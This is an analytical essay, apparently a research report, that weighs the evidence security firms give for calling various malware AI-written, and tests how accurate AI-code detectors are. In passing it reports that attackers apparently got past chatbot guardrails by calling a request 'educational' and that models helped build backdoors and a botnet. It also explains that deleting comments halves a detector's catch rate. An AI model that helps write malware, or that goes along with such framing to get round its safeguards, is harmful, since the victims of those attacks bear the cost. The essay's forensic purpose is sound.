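Security companies were already judging whether PowerShell scripts were AI-written two years before Slopoly. In April 2024, Proofpoint's *Security Brief* described an email campaign by TA547, a criminal group that probably breaks into networks and sells the access to others. The group sent fake invoices from the retailer Metro to dozens of organisations in Germany. Opening the attachment started a PowerShell script that loaded Rhadamanthys, which steals information. Each part of the script had a grammatically correct and "hyper specific" comment above it, which Proofpoint rarely saw in code by attackers or legitimate programmers. The company suspected that TA547 had used an LLM to write or rewrite the script, or had copied it from someone who had, but acknowledged that this was difficult to confirm. Dark Reading's *TA547 Uses an LLM-Generated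 Dropper to Infect German Orgs* nevertheless reported that AI had "clearly" generated the code.

Ilascu's *Malicious PowerShell script pushing malware looks AI-written* describes a test in which the news site BleepingComputer asked ChatGPT-4 for a script similar to TA547's and got back much the same comments and variable names. This showed that a model could have written TA547's script, but not how rarely a person would write one like it. The test also did not rule out that a person wrote the program without comments and a chatbot added them while tidying the code.

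### The KONNI backdoor

Check Point's researchers had a better clue that AI had written a backdoor used against software developers by KONNI, a group linked to North Korea. *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors*, published on 22 January 2026, describes how the attackers sent what looked like documents for blockchain projects, apparently to get the developers' credentials and cryptocurrency. A shortcut file in the same package started a chain of scripts that installed the backdoor.

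The backdoor began with two sentences of documentation explaining that only one copy would run at a time and that the script would send out system information every 13 minutes. The code below was divided into clear sections, each with one job. Check Point's researchers considered this much documentation unusual in malicious PowerShell, but wrote that clean structure and comments "alone are not sufficient" to show that AI wrote a script.

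The researchers were persuaded by a comment beside an identifier in the code, "your permanent project UUID". A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a long string of letters and digits that works like a serial number. The backdoor used this one to name a marker that it created in Windows when it started, so that a second copy would detect the marker and stop. Every sample from the campaign contained the same UUID. The researchers interpreted the comment as an LLM's note to its user about which value to customise.

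The attackers encrypted the file and wrote its text as sums of numbers, so it contained almost no readable words until the script ran. The comments presumably survived because this method disguises a script's text without removing any of it, so obfuscation does not always destroy stylistic evidence. KONNI's developers were less careless than whoever left Slopoly's comments in plain view, since they may have assumed that nobody would read theirs.

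### Why leftover text is stronger evidence than tidiness

A programmer working alone may well write tidy code, but has no reason to label a value as "your" UUID. The word makes sense only if whoever wrote the line expected someone else to use it. It therefore nearly rules out a tidy programmer writing for their own use, a possibility that X-Force's evidence about Slopoly leaves open.

A chatbot could have written the comment, but so could a colleague, someone selling the code, or whoever wrote a tutorial that KONNI's developers copied. Check Point Research notes that such comments are common in "AI-produced scripts and tutorials", which may or may not include tutorials written by people.

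People who share PowerShell code do write instructions for strangers. A script in frndlyy's *PowerShell Scripts and Snippets/One Liners*, a public collection for system administrators, displays the instruction "Put your forest name in DN format" and gives an example. (A forest is the top level of the directory in which a Windows network lists its users and computers.) The instruction is not in a comment, but anyone who pasted the script into their own program would copy the instruction too.

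Formal documentation is just as ordinary in legitimate code. In PowerShell Gallery's *ADEssentials.psm1*, a module for managing Windows networks, a function opens with a summary, a description and examples that use sample domain names. Its notes section contains only the words "General notes", which looks like template text that nobody filled in. If legitimate code contains all of this, the researchers were right not to rely on KONNI's opening documentation.

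The UUID comment fits a tutorial less well than these examples do. A tutorial's author who wanted readers to supply their own identifier would normally leave a blank or an obvious dummy, such as "YOUR-UUID-HERE". KONNI's script contained a working value, and the word "permanent" suggests that the writer meant the user to keep it. A chatbot might well do this after generating a UUID for one person, but it would be odd in a tutorial, because everyone who copied the code would get the same supposedly unique identifier.

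This is still an inference from a few words, and a developer could have replaced a tutorial's dummy value and left the comment next to it. As with Slopoly, the obvious check would be to search public code from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the researchers do not report doing this. Finding nothing would favour a chatbot, since other people could probably also find any tutorial that KONNI's developers could. Such a search is hardly necessary for leftovers like the citation markers that the DeepSeek chatbot adds to its answers, which no human author would type.

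Even if the comment certainly came from a chatbot, it would be weak evidence of how the rest of the file was written. KONNI's backdoor also looked for the tools that malware analysts use, raised its own privileges on the machine, and imitated a web browser to get past a filter on the attackers' server. A model may have written all of that, or KONNI's developers may have added it by hand to a simple script for reporting system information. Check Point's report variously calls the backdoor AI-assisted, AI-written and AI-generated. The comment is good evidence that the backdoor was AI-assisted, but it cannot establish that it was AI-written or AI-generated.

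### Comments about fixes in FIREPOWER

*APT Attacks Target Indian Government Using SHEETCREEP, FIREPOWER, and MAILCREEP* (Chang and Singh, 2026), also published that January, analysed several backdoors for the security company Zscaler. Zscaler believes with medium confidence that the attackers were a group with links to Pakistan. FIREPOWER, the PowerShell backdoor, had a different kind of leftover, comments with arrows pointing back at particular lines. One read "FIXED" and another "SINGLE FIX: return only strings". A longer comment justified a choice about file names by what "option A wants".

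The arrow is more useful to someone who has received a revised script and wants to know what is different. Programmers do mark their fixes, but they rarely need an arrow to find a line they have just changed. "Option A" is more revealing, because the code that Zscaler published defines no options. Chatbots often offer a user two or three ways to proceed, and the comment may be left over from such an exchange. Two colleagues could also have agreed on an option A, though that is less likely to have produced all three comments.

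Chang and Singh also looked for signs of human work. They concluded from the misspelling "extention" in the script that somebody had done part of the work by hand. This is reasonable, since models seldom misspell common words and the operators of a related backdoor also made typing errors in their commands. However, the misspelling is not conclusive, because a model may repeat a name that its user misspelled in the request. In IBM's report, Mühr lists only features that point towards AI, so readers cannot tell whether Slopoly had no signs of human work or X-Force did not look for them.

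### The "FULLY FIXED" script

The fullest set of leftovers comes from an intrusion on 3 June 2026. An attacker logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a script called Untitled1.ps1. The script saved lists of users, computers, groups and connected networks from Active Directory, the Microsoft system organisations use to manage their users and computers. It also wrote a summary as a web page and packed everything into a ZIP file. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a tool for copying files to Amazon's cloud storage.

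Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* appeared on 8 July. Huntress had rebuilt the script from a Windows log that records PowerShell code as it runs, and it published the whole script. Other analysts can therefore test Huntress' interpretation more thoroughly than X-Force's, for which they have only a redacted copy of the code.

#### The title

The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Huntress thinks it came out of a long exchange with a chatbot, in which the attacker asked for a script, ran it, pasted the error into the chat and tried the corrected version, repeating this until a version worked and they copied it out. The word "FULLY" fits this account because it suggests that an earlier fix had not been enough. "100% Working" may echo an impatient request. This evidence doesn't show how many rounds there were or which model the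 attacker used.

Like KONNI's comment, the title reassures somebody that the script now works, and the person who had just fixed it would not need reassurance. But people who post scripts on forums make the same promise to their readers, often in capital letters, so the attacker could have copied the script along with its title. A title this distinctive would be easy to search for. Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, says that the script did not come from a public repository. Huntress writes only that this exact file had never existed before, and does not describe a search for its parts.

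#### The placeholder server name

To read Active Directory, the script tried four methods in turn to find a domain controller, a server that holds a copy of the directory. If they all failed, it used a fixed server name, which Paganini gives as "Server1.HR.local". Huntress calls this a literal LLM placeholder, an example name that the attacker never replaced, and considers it the most glaring evidence in the script.

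The placeholder name is probably weaker evidence than the title. Documentation has always used invented server names, and the administrators' code above contains similar sample domains. Administrators have also long used PowerShell to gather Active Directory data for legitimate purposes. *Gathering AD Data with the Active Directory PowerShell Module* (Metcalf, 2017) covered the task five years before ChatGPT. An attacker who adapted a script from that period could easily have left a sample name in it. The name might even have belonged to a real server on an earlier victim's network. The placeholder is convincing evidence that the attacker did not read or edit the script closely, but people are as careless with code they copy as with code from a chatbot.

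#### Fallback methods, colours and the report

Huntress argues that a person would have chosen the best one or two ways of finding a domain controller, while a model told not to fail will produce every method it can. But a careful attacker might also want several, because the Active Directory commands for PowerShell are not installed on every machine and the script had to work on a network its user did not know. Taken together with the title, the number of methods may also reflect repeated revisions. If the attacker kept returning to the chatbot with errors, each failure could have added another fallback. That would explain why a script with so many precautions ended in a server name that did not exist.

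The script also printed its progress in cyan, green, red and yellow. Huntress regards this as a helpful touch typical of AI-generated code, though the analyst admits to liking coloured output too. Colour is a standard option of PowerShell's command for writing to the screen, so it is weak evidence of AI authorship. Chang and Singh drew a similar conclusion from emojis in the error messages of SHEETCREEP, another backdoor they studied. Programmers use emojis in such messages less often than they use colour.

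An attacker working quickly would have had little need for the web page, which summarised how well the collection had gone. Huntress suggests that the model added it without being asked. An administrator, however, could use such a page to report to a manager or an auditor. The code may therefore have been first meant for legitimate work, or a model may have written it in that style, but the page is not enough to tell which.

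Paganini also cites the file name, Untitled1.ps1, which Huntress did not use as evidence. He takes it as a sign that someone copied the code from a chat window and saved it without renaming it. Windows' own PowerShell editor gives this name to any new file, so it shows only that the attacker didn't bother to name the script, which they could have typed or pasted from anywhere.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* repeats this without qualification. A chatbot is the best explanation for the script because it accounts for the title, the accumulated fallbacks and the unwanted report together. But calling this undeniable would require stronger evidence, such as the chat itself, which Huntress did not have.

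### How Slopoly compares

X-Force reported no leftover instructions, notes about fixes or unedited placeholders in Slopoly. The script probably contained none, since any that Mühr found would have been the best evidence in the report.

This counts only slightly against AI authorship, because a user can delete such text and many chatbot scripts probably never contain any. Slopoly's builder also filled in the kinds of settings that a chatbot would tell its user to change. Whoever turned the script into a template had to edit those lines, and may have removed an instruction while doing so. KONNI's UUID, by contrast, stayed the same in every sample, so nobody needed to edit that line again.

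Slopoly's closest equivalent was the comment calling it a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", but that comment only describes the program and could have been written without anyone else in mind. "Your permanent project UUID" requires a second person, and "FULLY FIXED" makes much more sense with one.

| Script | Most telling text | Would a lone author write it for their own use? | The analysts' wording |
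|---|---|---|---|
| TA547's loader | A specific comment above each part | Yes, if unusually thorough | "suspected" |
| KONNI's backdoor | "your permanent project UUID" | Very unlikely | "strongly suggest" |
| FIREPOWER | "SINGLE FIX", "option A" | Possible but odd | "strongly suggest" |
| Untitled1.ps1 | "FULLY FIXED" | Possible but odd | "undeniably" |
| Slopoly | "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" | Yes, as a boast or a plan | "strongly suggests" |

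Slopoly's label exaggerates what the script can do, which is some evidence that a model wrote it. Check Point Research did not report any such exaggeration in KONNI's documentation. But an opening description can also become wrong without a model being involved. KONNI's documentation mentions one type of web request every 13 minutes, whereas Check Point Research describes the backdoor asking for commands at random intervals and shows it sending a different type of request. The two descriptions may concern different messages, but if they don't, somebody changed the script and forgot to update its opening lines. That explanation fits Slopoly less naturally, because somebody would have had to remove working polymorphic features.

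The same two reports are also relevant to Slopoly's unused Jitter function. One of KONNI's installation scripts tried to start a missing program, which the researchers explained as a remnant of an earlier version. SHEETCREEP contained code for reading a computer's network address but never used the result. Chang and Singh noted this but did not list it among their signs of AI. Both teams believed that a model had helped with the malware they studied, but neither counted abandoned code as evidence of this.

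By the standard Check Point applied to KONNI, Slopoly's comments, tidy names and error handling would not have been enough to judge it AI-written, which would have left only the "polymorphic" label as evidence. X-Force still wrote that its analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM developed the script. The KONNI and FIREPOWER reports used almost the same words, but they had leftover text to support them. X-Force's other phrase, "likely AI-generated", fits the evidence for Slopoly better.

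## Darktrace's use of an AI detector, and how accurate such tools are

An AI detector is software that estimates how likely a model is to have written a text or program. Most detectors learn from large numbers of examples by people and models, so they may pick up patterns that an analyst would miss. Researchers can also measure how often a detector is wrong, which is hard to do for an analyst's impression. X-Force reported no detector result for Slopoly, but Darktrace, another security company, used a detector in February 2026 on a script that its analysts also judged AI-generated because of the comments in the code.

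### The script in the honeypot

Darktrace runs honeypots, decoy servers that it leaves open to attack so it can watch what attackers do. *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into one and made it download and run a Python script. The script looked for servers with React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software, and installed a program on them that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. It infected 91 machines and earned the attacker about £5.

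The script opened with a comment calling it a "Network Scanner with Exploitation Framework" for "Educational/Research Purpose Only". Bill and Jones wrote that the overwhelming majority of the samples they analyse have far less commentary, and that people writing quick scripts care more about speed than clarity. They took the disclaimer as a sign that the attacker had got round a model's guardrails by calling the request educational. They then ran portions of the script through GPTZero, a commercial detector best known for checking essays, and reported that an LLM had "likely" generated the code.

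The disclaimer is weaker evidence than it looks. Programmers who publish hacking tools have long labelled them as educational to protect themselves, so the attacker could have copied the line from such a tool. The explanation also assumes that the model would otherwise have refused, which is doubtful because guardrails did little to hinder the attackers whose prompt logs Talos collected.

Darktrace published two other comments from the script without discussing them, and both resemble the leftover text in KONNI's backdoor. The end of the opening comment describes the script as "Docker-compatible" and says it needs only one extra Python library, which sounds like a reply to somebody's requirements. (Docker, which the honeypot left open, is a system for running programs.) A comment on the function that carries out the attack reads "DO NOT MODIFY THIS FUNCTION". It could be a model's warning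 to its user, but it could equally be the user's instruction to a model not to rewrite a part that already worked. In that case, the most important function in the script may have come from a person or from a public example of the attack.

Darktrace called the malware "fully AI-generated" and concluded that a single session with a model was enough to produce it. Its report contains no evidence of how many sessions there were or whether anyone edited the result. The comments in the script make it reasonable to think that a model wrote much of it, but they do not show that a model wrote all of it.

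### What a score of 76% means

According to SC Media's *AI-generated React2Shell malware infects 90-plus hosts*, GPTZero estimated that the text was "at least 76% AI-generated". Darktrace's written account gives no percentage, so the figure presumably comes from its screenshot of the GPTZero result, which is captioned as showing that the script was likely AI-generated.

SC Media's wording suggests that a model wrote at least three quarters of the text, but detectors usually report the estimated probability that a model wrote it. If the 76% score is such a probability, it leaves a 24% chance that a model did not write the text, so it is poor support for calling the text "fully AI-generated".

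Even the 76% confidence is hard to accept as a literal probability. A detector is well calibrated if models wrote about 76% of the texts it scores at 76%. Developers can check this only on texts whose authors they know, and the result holds for other material only if that material resembles the test texts and models wrote a similar share of it. Darktrace cites no such check for malware. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which GPTZero and other detectors designed for prose worked poorly on source code.

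Bill and Jones don't say which portions of the script they tested. If they picked the parts with the most comments, GPTZero was largely scoring English sentences. Its result would then be based mostly on the same comments that had already persuaded the analysts, and would add little evidence about the code itself.

Testing portions also raises the risk of a false positive, where a detector flags human-written code as AI. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for code and ran it on 19,445 files from projects started before 2022. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole files, but 9–10% of blocks of 8 or 16 lines and 17% of single lines. Darktrace's portions may have been longer than 16 lines, and GPTZero works differently, but an extract generally gives a detector less information than a complete file.

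### Sysdig's score of 85–90%

Another security company had used an AI detector before Darktrace did. In June 2025, *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* (Hernandez and Rizzo, 2025) described an attack on a customer of the security company Sysdig. The customer had accidentally exposed a server running Open WebUI, a program for working with LLMs, and an attacker used it to run a malicious Python script that mined cryptocurrency.

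The attacker had wrapped the script in 64 layers of encoding. After removing them, Hernandez and Rizzo thought the code had a style typical of LLMs. As an example, they cited the way values were placed directly inside text strings, which they called rare among hackers, although it is an ordinary technique in modern Python. They then checked parts of the script with what they called a "ChatGPT code detector", which rated the code "highly likely (~85–90%)" to be "AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted".

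Sysdig interpreted this score as the share of code written by AI, as SC Media later did with GPTZero's score. Hernandez and Rizzo had confirmed that a person wrote some of the code, and they considered the detector accurate because its score was below 100%. But the result was worded as a likelihood, and a likelihood of 85–90% would not mean that a person wrote the other 10–15%. Hernandez and Rizzo do not explain how they identified the human part. One function is named with a racial slur, which a mainstream chatbot would be very unlikely to choose.

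The detector also gave its reasons in prose, including "meticulous attention to edge cases" and uniform formatting. This suggests that it was a chatbot rather than a program trained and tested on code by known authors. If so, the 85–90% figure isn't based on a measured error rate. The chatbot would have generated the number the same way it generated the reasons, which closely resemble those X-Force gave for Slopoly.

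Chatbots have some ability to recognise AI-written code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose models on sorting programs into human-written and AI-written. The better one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 62 out of 100 when it reasoned step by step, compared with 46 for random guessing. That is far too weak to justify a figure like 85–90% for a single script.

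### Accuracy on unfamiliar code

AICD Bench is a collection of about two million code samples in nine programming languages, written by people and by 77 models. In one test, Orel and colleagues trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tried them on other languages and other kinds of program, such as research code and general-purpose software. They scored the detectors by macro F1, which averages performance on human code and on AI code, so a detector cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. A perfect score is 1.

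| Code the detectors were tested on | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of program | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar kind of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of program | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of program | 0.21 |

Slopoly would belong in the bottom row because PowerShell is not among the nine languages and a backdoor has little in common with a puzzle solution. The kind of program mattered even more than the language, probably because programmers follow different habits in different fields. For example, research code often has long explanatory comments, while puzzle solutions have few.

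On the test as a whole, all the trained detectors did worse than random guessing, so the patterns they had learned from the puzzles were misleading on other code. Orel and colleagues were testing the benchmark and did not try to build the best possible detector, so a commercial product trained on more varied code could well do better. But a detector's high accuracy on familiar code does not show how well it will perform on unfamiliar code.

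Every sample that all the detectors misclassified was human-written code labeled as AI-generated. Orel and colleagues examined this code and found no consistent signs of AI style, such as wordy comments or unusual names. They concluded instead that it was unlike the human-written examples in the training data. Human-written PowerShell malware would probably also be unlike those examples, so the main concern with a script like Slopoly is a false positive.

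The detector that Xu and colleagues built gave more encouraging results. It recognised complete files from four models that were not in its training data about as well as files from models that were. Its false-positive rate on the older human files was between 0.55% and 0.81%, depending on the version, or about six to eight of every 1,000 files. The rate for the worst language was about ten times the overall rate, or roughly 55 to 81 of every 1,000 files. No one knows where PowerShell would fall in this range, or whether its rate would be even higher.

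Avoiding false positives also meant missing a lot of AI code. When Xu and colleagues set the detector to flag only 1% of human files, it caught 47% of the files that a model had written or changed, averaged over six kinds of test. Their best version caught 16% on AICD Bench without retraining. They also tried six existing methods that need no examples of AI-written code and mostly rely on how predictable a text is. Each caught fewer than 1% of the AI files, which is no better than chance. A negative result for Slopoly would therefore have been very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

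### Comments and editing

At the same 1% setting, Xu and colleagues' detector caught 47% of the files with their comments and 21% after the comments were removed. Given only the comments, it caught 23%. An attacker could therefore more than halve the chance of detection by deleting the comments, which takes one command.

Slopoly still had its comments, which would have given this detector more evidence than most malware does. But they also make a positive result harder to interpret, because if comments contribute so much to a score, heavily commented human code may be more likely to cause a false alarm. In Orel and colleagues' analysis, explanatory words and comment symbols often led detectors to attribute human code to AI when the kind of program was unfamiliar.

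Some developers try to make their detectors less dependent on comments. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained with the comments removed from a random tenth of the examples. This was meant to reduce its reliance on features such as comment syntax, which differ between languages and would not help with languages absent from its training data.

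Detectors also struggle when a person and a model both worked on a program. Orel and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish human-written code, AI-written code, hybrids of the two, and code that models had written to look human. Many of the hybrids were programs that a person had written and a model had then rewritten. The best detector classified only 39% of the hybrids correctly and labelled 58% as fully AI-generated.

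Detectors also often miss AI-generated code when a model wrote only a small part of the file. Xu and colleagues tested their detector at a more lenient setting, where it wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written files. It caught 89% of the files that a model had completely rewritten, but only 13% of those in which a model had filled gaps in human code.

A high score therefore cannot distinguish a script written by a model from one written by a person and tidied up by a chatbot, which further weakens Darktrace's claim of "fully AI-generated" malware. X-Force would have had the same problem interpreting a positive result for Slopoly.

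### No test on PowerShell malware

None of these studies included PowerShell, the language Slopoly is written in, and there appears to be no published test of how well any detector distinguishes human-written from AI-written PowerShell, malicious or otherwise.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on PowerShell. The researchers collected 817 malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands, and compared a sample of them with LLM-written versions. They measured how similar the two sets were in text, quality and behaviour, but did not test whether anyone could tell which was which. Their collection could be a good basis for such a test if researchers could establish that people wrote the original scripts, for example by using only scripts that predate capable LLMs.

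Pianese and colleagues also point out that LLM training data contains little PowerShell. This could affect detectors too, since many are adapted from models trained on large collections of public code. A detector trained on little human-written PowerShell has a poor basis for classifying a script as unusual.

Li, S and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT-Android*, gathered the source code of 1,093 pieces of Android malware, dating from 2011 to January 2025, and looked for traces of LLM assistance. They concluded that LLMs were already contributing to malware "at least to some extent". This result doesn't measure how accurate detection is, because nobody knows which of the recent samples an LLM helped to write. The older samples could provide a false-positive rate for malware, since a detector would be wrong to flag any sample written before capable LLMs existed.

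X-Force therefore lost little by not publishing a detector score. Readers would have had no error rate for PowerShell malware to judge it by, and the score might have depended largely on the comments Mühr had already cited. It would have been more useful to run the same detector on a few hundred PowerShell backdoors from before 2022 and report how many it flagged.

### Identifying the model

An AI detector classifies a program as written by a human or by AI. Identifying which model wrote it is a different task, which involves choosing among many models, usually on the assumption that one of them wrote the code. Two studies have reported high accuracy at identifying the model.

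In the first study, Bisztray and colleagues had eight LLMs write 32,000 C programs from 300 task templates with varying details. In the second, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) gave 20 LLMs the same 250 programming tasks ten times each, which produced 50,000 programs. Both teams trained classifiers on most of the programs and tested them on the rest.

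| Models to choose from | Language | Best reported accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | C | 97.6% | 50% |
| Five, from different companies | C | 95.4% | 20% |
| Five, all from OpenAI | JavaScript | 95.8% | 20% |
| Ten | JavaScript | 94.6% | 10% |
| Twenty | JavaScript | 88.5% | 5% |

The JavaScript paper's detailed results are 93.6% for ten models and 86.8% for twenty, slightly lower than its headline figures. Either way, the classifiers did far better than guessing, even when distinguishing models from the same company. LLMs evidently do not share a single "AI style", which may be one reason a detector trained on some models can miss code by others.

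The two studies differ on how much comments matter. In C, removing them cut one classifier's accuracy at choosing among five models from 92.7% to 85.5%. In JavaScript, Tihanyi and colleagues also tested versions with shortened names and without comments or normal formatting, and their best classifier lost no more than six percentage points. They think it relied on deeper patterns, such as how a program passes data from one step to the next. If this is also true of PowerShell, a model's style could still be detectable after any changes that Slopoly's builder may have made to names. Neither team tested code whose author had deliberately tried to disguise it.

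Both studies tested the classifiers under conditions that an investigator rarely has. The classifiers learned from many programs by each model, all written for the same set of tasks, and every test program came from one of those models. Neither study included human-written code or a "none of these" option, so such a classifier would have attributed Slopoly to a model even if its author had typed the whole script by hand.

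AICD Bench tested detectors on a harder version of the task, attributing code to a human or to one of 11 model families. The best detector scored only 33 out of 100. It recognised 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 7% of those from DeepSeek's, and mistook nearly half of the code by StarCoder, a family of open models, for human work. The average score across all the detectors was 0.15 for models seen in training and 0.05 for unseen models.

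X-Force had one script and a long list of possible models. To find a match, it would have needed many PowerShell scripts from every plausible model, and it might still have left out the right one. Its failure to name the model is unsurprising given these results, and is not evidence against the judgement that a model wrote Slopoly. A confident match would not have proved that judgement either, because these classifiers are built on the assumption that the code is AI-generated.

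The research gives slight support to X-Force's guess that the model was "less advanced". Bisztray and colleagues say that very small models are easy to tell from GPT-4-class models by the length and complexity of their C programs and by whether the programs compile. Code quality can therefore indicate how capable a model is, at least when the gap between models is large and they have done the same tasks. However, Slopoly worked, so it did not show the clearest sign of a very weak model.

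## FunkSec and TuxBot: judging compiled malware

Slopoly and most of the other malware discussed so far were scripts, which analysts could read nearly as written. Compiled malware is harder to judge, as Mühr notes in IBM's report. The Interlock ransomware used in the Slopoly attack was compiled, so the fact that X-Force reported no signs of AI in it is weak evidence that people wrote it.

### What compilation removes

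Comments, blank lines and layout are some of the best clues to AI authorship, but a compiler discards them because the processor doesn't need them. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) compared human and LLM code and found particularly large differences in the ratio of comments to code and the use of blank lines.

Any text that the program displays, logs or sends must stay in the compiled file, because the program needs it while running. Windows programs often also contain a build date and a PDB path, the location of a debugging file on the developer's computer. The path can reveal a user name or the project's working name.

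Some of the program's structure survives too. Analysts recover it with a decompiler, which turns the instructions back into approximate source code. The result can be hard to follow because compilers rearrange programs to make them faster, for example by copying a function's instructions into every place that uses it. Check Point Research writes in *Inside Akira Ransomware's Rust Experiment* that, for an earlier study of Rust, a language common in newer malware, it compiled its own test programs with these optimisations turned off so that it could understand the output, but attackers have no reason to turn them off.

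If Slopoly had been a compiled program, X-Force would have lost much of its case.

| Evidence in Slopoly | What would probably remain after compilation |
|---|---|
| Comments, including the "polymorphic" label | Nothing |
| Accurate variable names | Usually nothing, unless the developer left debugging information in |
| Labels in network messages, such as "bot_ip" | The full text, unless the developer encrypted it |
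| Log entries | The full text, with the same exception |
| Error handling | The logic, in a less readable form |
| The unused Jitter function | Possibly nothing, because many compilers delete code that never runs |

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites work by Caliskan and colleagues showing that compiled programs keep enough of a programmer's habits to identify the author. But that method needs other programs by the same person for comparison. Distinguishing model-written code from human-written code would similarly require compiled examples of both, preferably of the same kind of malware and from the same compiler.

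### Log messages and emojis

For *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. In scripts, Kaye looks for comments that describe every function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. Decompiled code no longer has comments, so there she looks for log messages with a uniform structure and the good spelling and grammar of a professional product. Emojis can also survive in decompiled code.

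Kaye says that not all code with these features is AI-generated, and that to her knowledge she has not reverse engineered any malware written entirely by AI in her current job. So her account is an experienced analyst's impression of code that looked AI-written, with no confirmed cases to check it against. She still sees placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass", which come from example code on the internet. An analyst can't tell from such a name whether the developer copied the example by hand or got it from an LLM.

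Two companies have treated emojis in a compiled program as evidence of AI use. Group-IB's *Operation Olalampo* describes CHAR, a Rust backdoor that MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran, controls through Telegram. Group-IB found emojis in four debug messages and concluded that a model had probably written parts of the code. Unit 42, which calls the same backdoor LampoRAT, considered the emojis "a strong indication" of AI use. It argues that malware authors usually prefer plain markers such as "[+]", which display properly on any system, while models often add emojis when asked for a Telegram bot.

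The two assessments rest on the same few strings, so the second adds little to the first. The emojis are also weaker evidence of AI because the backdoor's messages appeared in a Telegram chat, where people often use them. Google's earlier report that MuddyWater used Gemini to write malware gave Group-IB better support than the strings did. That report makes AI assistance plausible, but it doesn't show which parts of CHAR a model wrote.

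### FunkSec

FunkSec is the name of a ransomware group and of its malware, which is written in Rust. The group appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. In *FunkSec*, published on 10 January 2025, Check Point Research doubted that number and traced the malware to an inexperienced developer, probably in Algeria. It judged the development of the group's tools "likely AI-assisted".

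Most of the evidence for this came from readable text. FunkSec's public scripts had extensive comments in perfect English, but its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The researchers saw similar patterns in part of the ransomware's source code, which someone in Algeria, probably the developer, uploaded to VirusTotal on 15 December.

The contrast in English is better evidence than X-Force had for Slopoly, because the comments can be compared with the group's other writing. Somebody or something else probably wrote the comments. However, the developer could have written the code by hand and asked a chatbot to translate or add comments, or copied parts of the code from a fluent English speaker.

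The group also released a chatbot for malicious work and linked its ransomware to AI in its own posts. The researchers thought the group had probably given its finished source code to an AI tool and posted the tool's description of it. If so, the posts are not evidence that AI wrote any of the ransomware.

The compiled program offered much less evidence. The researchers were struck by its repetition. It called a routine for disabling security software twice in a row and made five separate calls to the function that encrypts a folder and its contents. Typical ransomware would call such functions once. The researchers rightly did not present this as a sign of AI, since an inexperienced programmer who kept pasting in blocks of code could produce the same repetition.

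Kaspersky's *Inside FunkSec* (2025) added three signs that July: comments such as "placeholder for actual check", commands meant for different operating systems, and functions that the code declared but never used. Kaspersky does not specify which files these came from, but the comments must have come from source code or scripts, since a compiler would have removed them. The company attributed the unused functions to a model combining pieces of code without removing the unneeded parts, much as Mühr later explained Slopoly's Jitter function. People who copy code also leave unused functions in it. The placeholder comment is stronger evidence, though programmers also leave such notes for themselves.

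### Seven builds in six days

In August 2026, McBroom made a different argument, using only evidence that survives compilation. Unit 42 had found seven variants of FunkSec's ransomware on customers' computers, all with build dates between 1 and 6 January 2025. Their PDB paths contained the project names Dev, Funksec, Darkzone and Darkfunk. McBroom wrote that seven builds in six days "is a pace that suggests LLM-assisted development", because making a variant at that speed is more like writing a prompt than developing software.

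This would be reasonable if each build were a new program, but the seven variants shared a codebase and used similar techniques. A developer can change a ransom note, a password or a project name and recompile within minutes. Programmers often build a project many times a day, so a little over one build a day is not fast. McBroom does not report how much code changed between variants, and the argument depends on that figure.

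Check Point Research's findings suggest that some of the changes were small. The samples had two versions of the ransom note, one naming FunkSec and the other Ghost Algeria, and parts of the code repeated the same encryption step with different fixed values. But releases were often only days apart, and the group announced new features with each one, so the developer did more than rename files.

The six-day window also depends partly on which files happened to reach Unit 42's customers. Malware Analysis Space's *FunkSec Ransomware and Rust Reverse Analysis* (2025) examined a sample built on 31 December 2024, and the developer had uploaded the partial source code more than two weeks before that. A model would have saved an inexperienced developer the most time on the first working version, and the January build dates do not show how long that version took. McBroom also writes of seven variants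 but lists eight FunkSec files, all of which were already in Check Point Research's list from January 2025.

A developer can also accumulate many project names without using a model. The PDB paths that Unit 42 published from UDPGangster, another MuddyWater backdoor, include a project folder called "udp_3.0 - Copy - Copy". Windows adds "- Copy" to the name of a duplicated folder, which suggests that the developer made new variants by copying the old project and editing it.

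The build dates therefore add almost nothing to the case for AI assistance, since a person making small edits could have kept up the same pace. Comparing the seven programs function by function would be a better test. Large, working additions from one day to the next would be hard to explain if an inexperienced developer was working alone.

### TuxBot

TuxBot v3 Evolution is a botnet framework, a set of programs for taking over internet-connected devices and using them together to flood targets with traffic. Unit 42 described it in July 2026 after recovering its full source code and compiled copies for 17 types of processor. The source code is enough to settle whether an LLM helped write it, but the compiled copies alone probably would not have been.

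Several source files contained a model's reasoning in their comments. One comment begins "If the user insists on", where the user is the developer who asked for the code. Another, about files created earlier in the same conversation, reads "I created them so I should know?" These comments are even stronger evidence than KONNI's "your permanent project UUID", because no tutorial author or colleague would plausibly have written them.

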